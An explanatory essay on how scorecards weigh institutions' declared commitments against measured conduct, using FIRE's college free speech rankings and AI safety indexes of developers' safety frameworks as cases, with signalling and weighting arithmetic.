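# Rating Institutions by Declared Commitments Versus Measured Conduct

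## What counts as a declared commitment and what counts as measured conduct?

In February 2026, Indiana University adopted a statement of free speech principles, which earned its Bloomington campus extra points in a national ranking of colleges for free speech. Bloomington still ranked 256th of 261 institutions in the edition published that September, according to Indiana Public Media's *IU Bloomington ranked 6th to last in college free speech* (2026).

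The ranking is a scorecard, a published instrument that turns evidence about several institutions into scores, grades or ranks. Many scorecards combine two sorts of evidence. A declared commitment, or declaration, is anything an institution says it believes or will do, whether by endorsing a principle, signing a pledge or publishing a policy. Measured conduct is evidence of what an institution did, or of what resulted, gathered by a method that does not rely on the institution's own promise. A rater who combines the two has to decide how many points to give declarations. If they earn too many, institutions with well-written commitments can outrank those that behave better. If they earn none, the rater may discard information that helps to predict behaviour, and institutions have one less reason to put their commitments in writing.

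The problem arises in ratings of American universities on free speech and of artificial intelligence (AI) developers on safety. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US non-profit that defends free speech, has ranked colleges since 2020. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, scores developers' published safety policies.

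### Where the declarations came from

The principles that Indiana adopted are known as the Chicago Statement or the Chicago Principles. In July 2014 the president and provost of the University of Chicago, Robert Zimmer and Eric Isaacs, asked a committee of professors led by Geoffrey Stone, a legal scholar, to put the university's commitment to open debate into words. Zimmer and Isaacs (2015) announced the result to the campus on 6 January 2015 in *Statement on Free Expression at the University of Chicago*.

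The University of Chicago's *Report of the Committee on Freedom of Expression* argues that a university should not shield people from ideas they find offensive. People may argue against a speaker but may not obstruct the speech. The university may, however, restrict speech that breaks the law, defames someone, amounts to a genuine threat or harassment, invades privacy, or is "otherwise directly incompatible with the functioning of the University". It may also regulate the time, place and manner of expression.

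An adopter is an institution that has made a given declaration. Purdue University became the first public university to adopt the Chicago Statement, in 2015, and the Indiana Daily Student's *Whitten receives $100,000 raise, Chicago Principles adopted during Trustees meeting* (2026) counted Indiana University as the 117th adopter. Such counts combine different kinds of decision. *The Chicago Principles*, a list of adopters kept by the American Council of Trustees and Alumni (ACTA), records a governing board's vote for some institutions and a faculty vote for others. American University is listed because its faculty senate affirmed the principles, and the University of Massachusetts Boston because the senate of a single college did. A faculty senate can speak for professors, but it does not usually direct the campus police or the office that books rooms.

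Institutional neutrality is a university's policy of taking no official position on contested political and social questions. An older source for the policy is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), in which a committee under Harry Kalven argued that the university is "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic". The committee reasoned that a university cannot reach a collective opinion without overriding the members who dissent. It made an exception for threats to the university's own mission, and accepted that a university must sometimes act as a corporate body, for instance as a property owner.

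Few institutions followed for half a century. In February 2024, FIRE, the Academic Freedom Alliance and Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open inquiry in universities, jointly called for neutrality. Heterodox Academy's *The Rising Tide of Institutional Statement Neutrality* counts at least 148 adopters by the end of that year. FIRE's own list has been far shorter, with 30 names at one point, because FIRE counts a whole university system as one adopter, according to The College Fix. Not every adopter chose neutrality freely. Soucek (2026), in *The Institutional Neutrality Myth*, writes that campus speech groups encouraged universities to stop commenting on politics, federal funding conditions pressured them to, and some state legislatures forced them to.

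Indiana belongs partly in the last group. Its trustees adopted a neutrality policy in September 2024 to comply with state law (Hinnefeld, 2026), but FIRE does not count Indiana as neutral. Sean Stevens, FIRE's chief researcher, told Hinnefeld, a journalist, that the policy mainly bars employees from speaking for the university and does not make clear enough that the university itself is barred from issuing political statements. Whether an institution has declared a commitment can therefore depend on who reads the document.

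In AI the declarations are more recent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and other organisations joined later. Signatories promised that before the next summit, in France in early 2025, they would publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

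According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to name the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Many frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the framework requires stated safeguards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored such frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

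### A ladder of five kinds of evidence

The line between declared commitments and measured conduct is blurry. The ladder below orders evidence by how much it relies on the institution's own word, from entirely to not at all.

| Kind of evidence | University example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Indiana's trustees adopt the Chicago Statement | Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signs the Seoul commitments |
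| Written rule or policy | A campus rule against unapproved structures at protests | A capability threshold, with required safeguards, in a safety framework |
| Process the institution reports having carried out | Purdue's free speech seminar for new students | Safety tests that a developer describes in its own report on a model |
| Perception measure | FIRE's survey of students | A poll of a developer's staff on whether they could safely raise an alarm |
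| Independently recorded act or outcome | A cancelled art exhibition in FIRE's database | A press report that developers had not given a government institute the access they promised |

An endorsement is a declaration that consists only of signing or adopting a statement of principle. Indiana Public Media described Indiana's endorsement as "only symbolic", and *Chicago Principles*, a page on Indiana University's free speech site, presents the principles as a set of values and their adoption as the start of a dialogue. An endorsement leaves hard cases open. Two administrators can both claim to follow the Chicago Statement even if one lets tents stand on a lawn and the other clears them, citing the statement's clause on time, place and manner.

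The Seoul commitments are a little firmer than that, because signatories also promised a document by a set date, and anyone can check whether it exists. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* lists Zhipu among the original 16 signatories. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded no published framework for the company, now called Z.ai.

A binding written rule differs from an endorsement because it settles particular cases in advance and attaches consequences to them. According to FIRE, Indiana University administrators changed policy to prohibit unapproved structures the night before a planned pro-Palestinian protest in 2024. They posted the change online the next morning without notifying the student body or the organisers. Hours later, police arrested some protesters for trespassing after they cited the old rule and refused to take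 their structures down. Three students received year-long bans from university property. Adopting or dropping a statement of values would not have had that effect overnight. Courts can also review a rule. According to Hinnefeld, a federal judge blocked restrictions in an earlier version of Indiana's policy on expressive activity, and the trustees adopted the present version in June 2025.

FIRE accordingly rates written rules separately from endorsements. It gives a "red light" to a university with at least one policy that clearly and substantially restricts speech, a "yellow light" for vaguer or narrower restrictions, and a "green light" where no policy seriously threatens expression. A university does well with FIRE by having few restrictive rules, whereas an AI developer does well with SaferAI by having many detailed ones, because the two kinds of rule bind different people. A campus speech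 code binds students and staff, and the university enforces it. A safety framework binds the company that wrote it, and that company mostly judges its own compliance.

Legislators have begun to change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of "violation" remains unclear. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

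Legal force adds little when the text commits the company to nothing definite. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including a pause in development. Such a sentence is closer to an endorsement than to a rule, even in a forty-page policy, so a rater has to classify it by its wording rather than by the document's title.

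Processes that an institution reports about itself fall between declaration and conduct. Purdue's general counsel, Steve Schultz, told Hinnefeld that the university developed a required seminar on free speech for all incoming students. This is more than a promise because it describes something that has already happened and required money and staff time, and a reporter could check it by asking a few freshmen. But the claim comes from Purdue itself, which chose which activity to mention. The seminar is also an input, so its existence doesn't show what administrators do when somebody demands that they cancel a speaker.

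The AI equivalent is the system card, a developer's report on a released model that includes its safety test results. A developer that chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results controls the evidence. Results count as independently recorded evidence when an outside body runs the tests and publishes its own account, even if the developer reprints them in the system card.

A perception measure is a survey of how people see an institution, so it is neither a declaration nor a direct record of conduct. FIRE asks students how clear it is that their administration protects free speech and how likely it would be to defend a speaker in a controversy. The answers do not depend on the administration's own claims, but students can be mistaken, and they may be reacting to something the university does not control. Steve Sanders, a law professor at Indiana, told Hinnefeld that many of his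 colleagues wrongly believe a 2024 state law on "intellectual diversity" stops them from raising controversial topics in class, which may lead students to think the university is hostile to free speech. Memories of past events also affect the answers. Stevens attributes much of Indiana's poor showing to its handling of protest encampments in the spring of 2024.

FLI also uses a survey, but its answers are self-reports from companies on subjects such as whistleblower protection. The grades from FLI's expert panel are instead judgements that the panellists make after reading several kinds of evidence.

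An act or outcome counts fully as measured conduct when it is independently recorded. FIRE maintains databases of attempts to cancel events, punish scholars and punish students. It finds incidents through case submissions, news alerts and manual searches, and researchers and attorneys then check each one against set criteria. In one entry for Indiana, administrators cancelled a retrospective of paintings by Samia Halaby, a Palestinian-American artist, after museum employees raised concerns about her social media comments on Gaza.

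Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* gives an example from AI. Four large developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. A single press report is weaker evidence than a file that attorneys have reviewed, but its information does not come from the companies' promises.

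Some items are hard to classify. FIRE's conduct components include a bonus for a university that publicly defends free speech while critics are demanding a cancellation or a punishment. The bonus rewards a statement, but one made under pressure, and for the full bonus the university must not investigate, censor or sanction the speaker it has defended. Those conditions seem a fair reason to treat the statement as conduct. The ladder as a whole ranks evidence by its independence from the institution, not by its accuracy. A database can miss incidents, and a well-drafted rule may be a good guide to what officials will do.

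### Three questions that need different evidence

People who argue about scoring declarations often conflate three questions. One is whether a declaration describes conduct, which a researcher can test by comparing the behaviour of adopters and non-adopters. The cause of any difference does not matter for this question. If adopters treat unpopular speakers better on average, a prospective student learns something from the endorsement even if it changed nobody's mind.

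Organisation scholars use "decoupling" to mean a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. The September ranking is too early to show such a gap at Indiana, because the speech controversies that FIRE counted against the university date from 2024 and 2025, before the trustees adopted the Chicago Statement. The university's termination of an instructor who had shown a slide calling the slogan "Make America Great Again" covert racism may be an early test, but Stevens told Hinnefeld that it came too late for the 2027 edition.

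It is harder to establish whether a declaration changes conduct, because the researcher has to estimate what the institution would have done without it. DePauw University, also in Indiana, ranked last in the first two editions of FIRE's rankings. ACTA records that it adopted the Chicago Statement in May 2022, and it now ranks near the top. Over the same years, its president reformed the university's speech policies. Adopting the statement may have helped her do this, or it may have been one part of reforms she already intended to make. The Seoul commitments raise the same difficulty. The UK government announced that developers would publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so", and the summit cannot have caused a company to create a framework it already had.

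Scoring declarations may also change which institutions make them. Stevens (2025) announced in *2026 College Free Speech Rankings* that schools could now earn points for endorsing the Chicago Statement or institutional neutrality. In the same edition, FIRE advised Indiana University that it could improve by adopting both. Indiana's president opened a review of the Chicago Principles in November 2025, and the trustees voted for them three months later. The university may have been responding to the ranking, but there are other possible explanations. Late in 2025, it had fired its student media director and cancelled the printing of the student newspaper, and FIRE had paid for billboards at the entrances to Bloomington in protest. The university itself cites its core values and academic mission as its reasons.

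FLI gives AI companies similar advice. Its index lists ways each company can raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and for Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek these include publishing a full safety framework. Stelling and colleagues see this kind of pressure as a benefit of public assessment, since a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to improve.

They are right to the extent that the new declarations change conduct, because then a scorecard that draws in more adopters does good. Otherwise, it attracts institutions that want the points and carry on as before, and each of them makes the declaration a less reliable guide to how adopters behave.

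## When does counting declarations distort a rating?

Counting declarations distorts a rating when it makes the rating a worse guide to conduct than it would be without them. That depends on how closely declarations match conduct, how much they affect the final scores, and how well the rater can observe conduct directly. Sociologists and economists have found reasons to expect institutions' declarations to match their conduct only loosely, although some of the same work suggests when the match should be close.

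### Why formal policy and practice come apart

The idea of decoupling goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so many formal offices, programmes and rules when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. They answered that these structures bring legitimacy. People come to see certain arrangements as marks of a properly run organisation, and an organisation that adopts them gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve its work. For example, a firm puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, and the signs serve that purpose even if nobody enforces them.

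General rules often fit particular cases badly, and an organisation that checked its own compliance closely would record its own inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected formal structure to diverge from everyday activity. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and neglect data on results, so that a hospital attends to how many patients it treats and tries to ignore its cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often accept credentials and stated goals at face value because inspection would unsettle their relationship with the organisation. A rater who awards points for a statement of principle without checking what followed similarly takes the statement at face value.

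Decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers can inspect a car, but that it is harder to discredit a high school graduate. By that reasoning, decoupling is likely in both campus free expression and the prevention of rare AI disasters. But their article offers a theoretical argument with illustrations and does not estimate how often policy and practice diverge, so a rater cannot use it to dismiss any particular declaration as empty. They also did not regard the gap as fraud. They thought that public displays of commitment could bind staff to make things work behind the scenes, and they took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do worse in the long run.

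Later fieldwork supports the point about motive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressures. When parts of a firm responded without company-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Seventeen firms are too few to show how common each pattern is, but they are enough to show that a gap doesn't prove dishonesty. A university president may sincerely endorse free expression while the office that books rooms continues as before.

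Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that attention to the gap between policy and practice hides a more prevalent and more consequential kind of decoupling, between means and ends. They expected this second kind where the link between activities and results is hard to see. There, monitoring and evaluation make the organisation's internal structure more complex, keep it in permanent reform and often divert resources from its core goals.

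Purdue's seminar on free speech could fail in two ways. The university could announce it and never hold it, which would be a gap between policy and practice. Or every freshman could attend and students could remain just as afraid to speak, which would be a gap between means and ends. An AI developer could likewise run every test its safety framework promises and learn little about the dangers that matter. Checking only whether an institution kept its promises would miss this second kind of failure. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), an article on corporate social responsibility, therefore urges researchers to study what companies' programmes do for society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out.

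An institution may also behave well but decline to write its practice down, because a written policy would raise expectations and make the practice harder to abandon. A rating that rewards declarations will score such an institution too low.

### When a declaration separates good performers from bad

Adopters may still behave better on average. Whether they do depends partly on who finds adoption worthwhile as a signal. The standard model of signaling comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot see how productive applicants are, but can see their education. Suppose that half the applicants would produce 1 unit of value and half would produce 2, and that the employer pays each applicant the output it expects from them. Suppose also that education does not affect productivity, and that any given amount of it takes the less productive applicants twice as much money and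 effort as the others.

If the employer pays 2 to applicants with a certain qualification and 1 to everyone else, the qualification is worth 1 in extra pay. If getting it costs the more productive applicants less than 1 and the less productive applicants more than 1, only the more productive will get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, even though nobody learned anything by getting the qualification.

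When the costs do not differ in this way, the signal fails. Spence described an equilibrium in which everyone acquires the qualification because the employer assumes that anyone without it belongs to the less productive group. If the two groups are equal in size, the employer pays 1.5 to everyone who has the qualification, so it is worth acquiring for anyone whose cost is below 0.5. The requirement can persist indefinitely even though it conveys no information about productivity.

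An endorsement of the Chicago Statement looks like a poor signal by this standard, because a board vote is about as easy at a university that does not protect unpopular speakers as at one that does. But signing may cause trouble later. If a university signs and then cancels a lecture, its critics can quote the statement against it, so a university that expects to cancel lectures has more reason to worry about signing. The endorsement can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of university, but only if journalists, courts or campaigners hold adopters to their word.

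Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model by limiting it to people who enter a market so rarely that they have no reason to build a name for honest signalling. Universities and AI companies do have a reason, because they make public commitments year after year. Their declarations might be informative even if every institution could make them equally easily, provided that people remember which ones each institution kept.

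In Spence's model, once a qualification separates the groups, making it harder to obtain uses up resources without improving the sorting, so a rater gains nothing merely by demanding a longer policy document. The reward for a declaration must also be greater than the burden of making it for good performers and less than the burden for poor ones. If that burden is equivalent to 2 points for good performers and 5 for poor performers, a reward of 3 points attracts only the good performers, while a reward of 6 attracts everybody. A rater that gives too many points for a declaration can therefore make it uninformative. The employer in Spence's model would notice, because it sees how its recruits perform and revises its beliefs. A rater with a fixed formula has no such correction unless somebody periodically compares the declarations with conduct.

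### What the weight does to accuracy

Suppose that D is an institution's declaration score and C its true conduct. Standardise both, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Let p be the correlation between them, which would be 1 if declarations tracked conduct perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated to it. The rater gives declarations a weight w, between 0 and 1, and conduct the rest:

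R = wD + (1 − w)C

The covariance of the rating with true conduct is wp + (1 − w), because D has covariance p with C, and C has covariance 1 with itself. The variance of the rating is w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)p. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the rating and true conduct:

corr(R, C) = (1 − w + wp) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)p)

If the link is weak, with p = 0.2, equal weights give a correlation of 0.6/√0.6, or about 0.77. Putting 80% of the weight on declarations lowers the correlation to 0.36/√0.744, or about 0.42. The value of 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for universities or AI companies. The table shows results for other values.

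| Weight on declarations | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The correlation is as high as 0.77, even though half the rating is nearly irrelevant, because the other half is conduct itself. A plainer measure is how often the rating puts the better-behaved of two randomly chosen institutions ahead. If the scores follow bell curves and p is 0.2, this happens about 93% of the time when declarations carry 20% of the weight, 78% when they carry 50% and 64% when they carry 80%. Picking by coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

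Giving declarations a small weight therefore does almost no harm to a rating, even if they are pure noise. Most of the harm comes once they count about as much as conduct, or more. Defenders and critics of declaration points can both be right if they are discussing different scorecards.

### Why a rater might still count them

The calculation above is biased against declarations because it assumes that the rater can see true conduct, and such a rater would need no other evidence. Real raters have an imperfect measure, such as a database that misses incidents. Let M be such a measure, also standardised, and let r be its correlation with true conduct. Suppose for now that its errors are unrelated to whether an institution has made the declaration.

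The best linear prediction of conduct then uses both pieces of evidence. Ordinary regression algebra gives them weights in these proportions:

weight on D : weight on M = p(1 − r²) : r(1 − p²)

The term r² is the share of the variation in conduct that the measure explains, so 1 − r² is the share it leaves unexplained. A declaration has weight only if it is related to conduct and the measure leaves some variation unexplained. If the measure is perfect, r is 1 and the declaration's weight is zero.

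If p stays at 0.2 and the measure is decent, with r = 0.6, the weights on the declaration and the measure are in the ratio 0.128 to 0.576, so the declaration receives about 18% of the total. Including it raises the correlation between prediction and conduct only from 0.60 to 0.61. With a poor measure, r = 0.3, the ratio is 0.182 to 0.288 and the declaration receives about 39%. The correlation then rises from 0.30 to 0.35, which is a larger gain, but the prediction is still weak.

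This is the best statistical case for counting declarations, and it is stronger when the conduct measure is less accurate. With r = 0.6, a rater can put up to about 32% of the weight on declarations before the rating becomes less accurate than the conduct measure alone. At 50%, the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.53. If records are poorer and r = 0.3, the limit rises to about 69%, so a 50% weight would improve the rating.

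How much weight a declaration deserves depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If the people who judge conduct have read the declarations and favor institutions that made them, M already includes part of D, and separate points for the declaration count that part twice. Conversely, students at an institution with a free speech policy may report more violations because the policy gave them a basis for complaints. The records would then make adopters look worse than they are, and the declaration would deserve more weight than the formula gives it. Other errors in the conduct data, such as missed incidents, would lower r.

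### Why the published maximum can mislead

The weight w in these formulas applies to scores with equal spread, but published scorecards usually list each component's maximum points instead. A component that gives every institution the same score cannot change the ranking, whether its maximum is 5 points or 50. A component's influence depends on how much its scores differ between institutions and how those differences correlate with scores on the other components.

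A scorecard might award up to 80 points for conduct and 20 for a declaration, so that declarations appear to carry a fifth of the weight. In this example, most institutions have similar records, and conduct scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points. A fifth of institutions have made the declaration and receive all 20 points, while the rest receive none. The standard deviation of an all-or-nothing award is its point value times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of institutions that receive it. For the declaration, that is 20 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 8 points, twice the standard deviation of conduct scores.

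In the earlier formula, w is 8/12, or about 67%, rather than the 20% implied by the published maximum. With p = 0.2, this difference lowers the rating's correlation with conduct from 0.97 to about 0.58.

By the same arithmetic, declarations can become harmless. Once q passes one half, the spread shrinks as more institutions adopt, and when all have signed, every institution gets the same 20 points. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing a good deal in practice. Where organisations do look alike on paper, declarations barely affect the order. They affect ranks most when adoption is partial and conduct scores are bunched together. Such bunching is common when conduct consists of rare events and most institutions have none on record.

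### What changes once declarations earn points

The calculations so far treat p as fixed, but institutions can read a scoring formula, and their response may change the relationship it relies on. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more that pressure distorts the activity the indicator was supposed to monitor.

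A made-up group of 100 universities shows how p can fall. Half of them treat controversial speakers well. Before any scorecard counts it, 30 of the good performers and 10 of the poor ones have adopted a statement of principle. Three-quarters of adopters are good performers, compared with a third of non-adopters, and the correlation between adoption and conduct is about 0.41.

Then a rater starts giving points for the endorsement. Another 5 good performers sign, along with 25 poor ones that want the points and change nothing else. The adopters now include 35 good and 35 poor performers, and the rest include 15 of each. The correlation between endorsement and conduct is now zero, so an endorsement is no longer informative. If the rater gave endorsements half the weight and measured conduct perfectly, the rating's correlation with conduct would drop from 0.84 to 0.71 without any change in the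 formula.

If the points had instead attracted the 20 good performers that had never signed, and no poor ones, the correlation would have doubled to about 0.82. Spence's cost condition determines which outcome is more likely. Poor performers will sign if an endorsement takes little effort and has no later consequences, but not if it exposes them to embarrassment or legal liability.

Suppose instead that the same 25 poor performers sign and then begin to treat speakers well. The correlation ends up at about 0.38, slightly below where it started, but 75 universities now behave well instead of 50. The scorecard would seem to have achieved nothing if it were judged only on how well endorsements predict conduct, even though signing had led 25 more universities to treat speakers well.

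Whether institutions improve their conduct or only sign declarations depends partly on what else they could do with the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

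In the two-task version of the model, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is the effort that the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If the tasks compete for time, k is positive and the reward should be smaller. If k is large enough, the employer does best to offer no reward at all, even for a useful task that it can measure perfectly. If doing one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the reward should be larger.

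Drafting a policy could have either effect. A safety team that spends three months polishing a framework for outside graders has three months less for testing models, so rewarding the document hurts. But rewarding it helps if the team has used the drafting to decide in advance who can halt a release, and on what evidence, since that team may handle the next dangerous result faster and better. For a bare endorsement, k is probably close to zero, since a vote takes an afternoon. The danger there is that many poor performers will endorse too. Diverted effort is a more serious worry for long and detailed policies.

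Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people do some worthwhile work without any incentive. If teachers did not, an employer who stopped rewarding test scores would get no teaching at all. Applied to institutions, the assumption is that many would protect speakers or test their models without being rewarded for it. A rater who thinks this is false should be more willing to reward declarations, because there is less good conduct to crowd out.

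Measures of conduct are open to the same pressures. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to raise her own performance rating. A university could lower its count of cancelled speakers by quietly discouraging students from inviting them. But declarations are easier to produce, because almost any governing board can issue an endorsement, while hiding or preventing incidents takes continued effort and carries some risk of exposure.

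### How distortion would show up

The easiest check is to remove the declaration points and recompute the ranks. If hardly any institution moves, declarations have not distorted the ranking, even if they are empty. If many move, declarations do affect the ranking, but the version that includes them could still be more accurate. Finding out which version is more accurate requires comparing both with evidence of conduct that was used in neither.

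That requires measuring how well declarations predict conduct, and noise makes a real link look weaker than it is. Under the assumptions above, the observed correlation between declarations and measured conduct is p times r. A true correlation of 0.2 appears as 0.12 with the decent measure and as 0.06 with the poor one. Among the 261 institutions in FIRE's ranking, chance alone typically shifts the observed correlation by about 0.06, so a researcher would struggle to distinguish 0.06 from no correlation. Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, chance typically shifts it by about 0.35, so a correlation near zero would be almost no evidence that the two are unrelated. For AI developers, comparing particular promises with particular acts is more useful.

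Counting declarations distorts a rating when their effective weight, after allowing for spread, exceeds the limit that their predictive value supports. A low correlation alone does not establish distortion, because a weak predictor may already have a suitably small weight. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.6, an effective weight of 15% is defensible, but 60% is too high.

The remaining sign is that institutions adopt a declaration without changing their conduct. A researcher would compare each adopter's conduct before and after its declaration, then compare the change with that of similar institutions that made no declaration over the same period. Adopters that already behaved well have little room to improve, so a flat record among them proves nothing. Institutions with poor records that adopted after the points became available are more informative. Improvement among them would be as hard to interpret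 as DePauw's rise in the rankings, but a lack of improvement is easier to interpret. If they climb the ranking on declaration points while their treatment of speakers, or their testing of models, stays the same, the ranking overstates their progress.

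## How much do endorsements and written policies move a university's free speech ranking?

FIRE lets a university earn up to 6 points for endorsements, in a ranking whose average score is about 61. Those points barely change a university's place at the bottom of the table, but they can move it a hundred places in the crowded middle. FIRE's rating of written speech rules can move a score even more, by 15 points.

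### How FIRE builds the score

FIRE published its full method for the 2026 edition of its ranking, released in September 2025. A university's score is the sum of 12 components. Six come from a survey of its students, three from its documents and three from its record in speech controversies.

| Component | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort expressing ideas | Survey | 5 to 15 |
| Self-censorship | Survey | 3 to 20 |
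| Disruptive conduct | Survey | 3 to 20 |
| Administrative support | Survey | 2 to 20 |
| Openness | Survey | 0 to 10 |
| Political tolerance | Survey | 3 to 15 |
| Chicago Statement | Document | 0 or 3 |
| Institutional neutrality | Document | 0 or 3 |
| Rating of written speech rules | Document | −10 (red), −5 (yellow) or +5 (green) |
| Attempts to cancel events, punish scholars and punish students (three components) | Record | Up to +2 or −5 for each controversy |

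A university can score from 16 to 100 points on the survey components and from −10 to +11 on its documents. Before controversies are counted, the lowest and highest possible scores are therefore 105 points apart. Documents account for 21 of those points, including 6 for endorsements.

For each survey component, FIRE averages the students' answers and rescales the average to the range in the table. All six components measure perceptions, and two of them reflect students' opinions more than the university's behaviour. For Disruptive Conduct, FIRE asks students whether it is ever acceptable to shout down a speaker, block an audience or use violence to stop a speech, rather than counting actual disruptions.

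FIRE measures Political Tolerance by asking students whether their campus should allow six hypothetical speakers, three with views likely to offend conservatives and three with views likely to offend liberals. It scores the two groups of speakers separately, averages the scores and subtracts the gap between them. A campus that scores 15 for one group and 9 for the other gets 12 − 6 = 6, while a campus that scores 9 for both gets 9. The first campus gets a lower score because its tolerance is uneven, even though it is at least as tolerant of each group as the second.

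Administrative Support is the only component directly about the people who run the university, and it measures what students believe about them. Some components also overlap. Sanders, the Indiana law professor, told Hinnefeld that some questions seem "squishy" and asked how self-censorship differs from discomfort about sharing ideas. The components for self-censorship and discomfort can together contribute 35 points.

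Most of the score measures perception rather than recorded conduct, but half of the components in FIRE's formula use evidence other than student responses. College Pulse, which runs the survey for FIRE, is therefore wrong to claim in *The 2027 College Free Speech Rankings Are Here* (2026) that "the whole thing rests on what enrolled students told us".

How a university handles speech controversies directly affects its score. A university loses 5 points for firing a tenured professor, 3 for revoking a speaker's invitation or expelling a student over protected speech, and 1 for investigating a scholar. It gains 2 points if it clearly defends free speech during a controversy and explains why free speech matters, or 1 if it leaves out the explanation. Each bonus or penalty shrinks by a point every calendar year.

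### Where the endorsement points came from

Before the 2026 edition, endorsements earned a school no points. FIRE's *The new and improved College Free Speech Rankings* (2022) describes the older method, which standardised scores to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, then adjusted each score for the school's written rules. In 2025 FIRE dropped the standardisation, added the two endorsements and introduced letter grades. It also recalculated earlier scores by the new method so that schools could compare results across years.

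FIRE's description of its method includes only a short reason for counting each endorsement. It says that adopting the Chicago Statement "reflects an explicit support for free expression", and that neutral universities leave political questions to their students and faculty. Stevens told the Washington Examiner (*Columbia scores an ‘F’ for free speech climate*) that the top-ranked colleges had both policies and generally handled controversies well, but that most others were not doing "the bare minimum".

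FIRE's *The University of Tennessee, Knoxville* recommends that the university adopt both endorsements and forcefully defend speech during controversies, and predicts that these steps will build trust in the administration. That is another reason to want universities to make declarations, but none of these reasons is evidence that adopters have treated speakers better.

The endorsement points seem to have kept their value in the 2027 edition, published in September 2026. FIRE's page on Tennessee describes the same 12 parts and offers a calculator, "How to Improve Your School", that shows how different policies would change the score. Kenyon College scored 63.6, and one more endorsement would have raised it to 66.6, according to the Kenyon Collegian's *Kenyon gets a D in free speech, 2027 FIRE ranking reports* (2026).

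The article is inconsistent about which endorsement Kenyon lacks, but the difference is 3 points either way. The article does not cover the rating of written rules, so it is less certain that the 2026 values for that rating apply to 2027 scores.

### How a signature compares with a record

FIRE rewards endorsements generously compared with conduct. A university that defends a speaker under pressure and explains its reasons earns 2 points, which drop to 1 the following year and then to zero. A university that endorsed the Chicago Statement ten years ago still earns 3 points.

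Penalties also fade. Revoking a speaker's invitation lowers a university's score by 3 points in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. A university that did this once a year would have a steady penalty of 6 points, which would cancel the 6 points it got for making both endorsements. On these components, it would tie with a university that had endorsed nothing and never revoked an invitation. Firing one tenured professor subracts fewer points, even in the first year, than the two endorsements add.

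A controversy can lower a university's score by more than the direct penalty, because it can also change students' answers. Administrative Support alone has a range of 18 points. Stevens told the Washington Examiner that the lingering effects of how administrators reacted to protests over the Israel-Hamas war were a major factor in Barnard and Columbia finishing in the bottom two places. A cancellation may therefore lower a score by much more than 3 points if students remember it, but may not if few of them hear about it.

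### What three or six points buy

In the middle of the table, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in rank. In the 2026 edition, Yale scored 62.5 and ranked 58th, while Princeton scored 56.2 and ranked 160th, 102 places lower.

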